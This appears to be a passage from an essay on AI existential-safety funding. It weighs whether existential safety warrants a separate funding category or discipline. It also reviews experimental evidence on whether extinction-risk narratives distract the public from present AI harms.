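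Markets may neglect the work too. Bostrom describes the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so companies have too little incentive to provide it. Roytburg and Miller similarly warn that market forces could lead companies to treat alignment as an externality, a problem whose harms fall on other people. This isn't entirely unique to existential risk, since biased lending software also harms people who aren't customers of the company that makes it. But those people can sue, and the fear of a lawsuit may make the company more careful, whereas no court could collect damages for human extinction.

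Neglect also varies from project to project, so the fact that a project concerns existential risk isn't enough for an applicant to claim that the market neglects it.

Critch uses a separate term because he thinks blurring "safety" and "existential safety" misleads technical researchers. Somebody who wants to help prevent extinction might hear that robustness is an important part of AI safety, spend five years on it, and contribute very little to that goal. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh makes this worry more concrete, because the largest group in their table, noise and outliers, is closely related to the field that Critch gave only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. His score may be wrong, but it would be hard to debate it without a term for existential safety.

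### A funder's category and a discipline

A separate discipline needs a stronger justification than a separate funding category, because a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. A charity that funds only heart disease research doesn't have to prove that heart disease matters more than cancer, because other charities can fund other research. Similarly, if AI harm research received $1 billion a year and one funder reserved $10 million of it for existential safety, everyone else could still divide the other 99% on merit.

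The comparison becomes less reassuring as the funder's share grows. If the funder supplied half of the money, researchers would rewrite their proposals and students would choose their topics to suit it, and its category would start to work like a discipline. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' philanthropy in AI safety, cultured meat and neglected tropical diseases, and found that this philanthropy involves ambitions to direct the production of knowledge and redraw the boundaries of expert communities, although people within the movement dispute these ambitions.

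The Institute's fellowships fall somewhere in between. The programme is small, with 21 named fellows, but the PhD award lasts five years, long enough to influence what kind of researcher someone becomes. The membership scheme, which exists to build a community, is even closer to a discipline. A funder in this position could reduce the danger by appointing some reviewers who work on present harms and encouraging its fellows to publish at general conferences.

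Several of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical recommendations are compatible with a funder having a separate category for existential safety. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same venues, and they don't want AI companies to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A company could merge its teams and still keep a separate budget for existential safety. But they also want AI safety funders to be open to research that isn't explicitly presented as reducing catastrophic or existential risk. The coherent-plan condition conflicts with this, because it makes applicants with other aims explain how their work connects to existential safety.

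### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

The most common public objection to the category is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said policymakers must not let apocalyptic concerns distract them from more immediate issues. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

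These critics could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that politicians spend less time on them, or that researchers get less money to study them. Any of these could be true without the others.

The best evidence is about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were assigned to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

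Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be. As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the last. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading no headlines.

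| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential risk distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Participants in the June experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

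The drop of 0.42 is what the critics predicted. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would appear significant at the 5% level by luck alone. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance. It also did not reappear in June. The 95% range for the June result runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as large as May's unlikely. The May experiment, however, included Britons and had each participant rate fewer statements, so a small effect under some conditions is still possible.

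A bigger limitation is that reading five headlines in a survey is very different from following years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a government has to divide limited time and money among them. Emma Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems when she spoke to the University of Zurich.

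Warning about extinction may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want to influence public opinion, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but they may also favour their own approach.

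There is much less evidence about politicians and money. Jacob Metcalf, a programme director at the research institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and asked how much attention that takes up. If the figure is right, it shows an effort to influence Congress, but not that Congress did less about bias or privacy as a result. Researchers could test this by comparing how committees with and without such fellows spent their hearings before and after the fellows arrived.

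Whether funding for existential safety takes money from work on present harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. The $25 million that the Institute announced in 2021 came from a cryptocurrency gift, and there is no particular reason to think the donor would have spent it on fairer court software. A university with one post to fill, however, may appoint a specialist in deceptive AI instead of a specialist in discrimination. A study that only added up grants for existential safety would count both as distraction, although only the university's choice took anything away from work on present harms.
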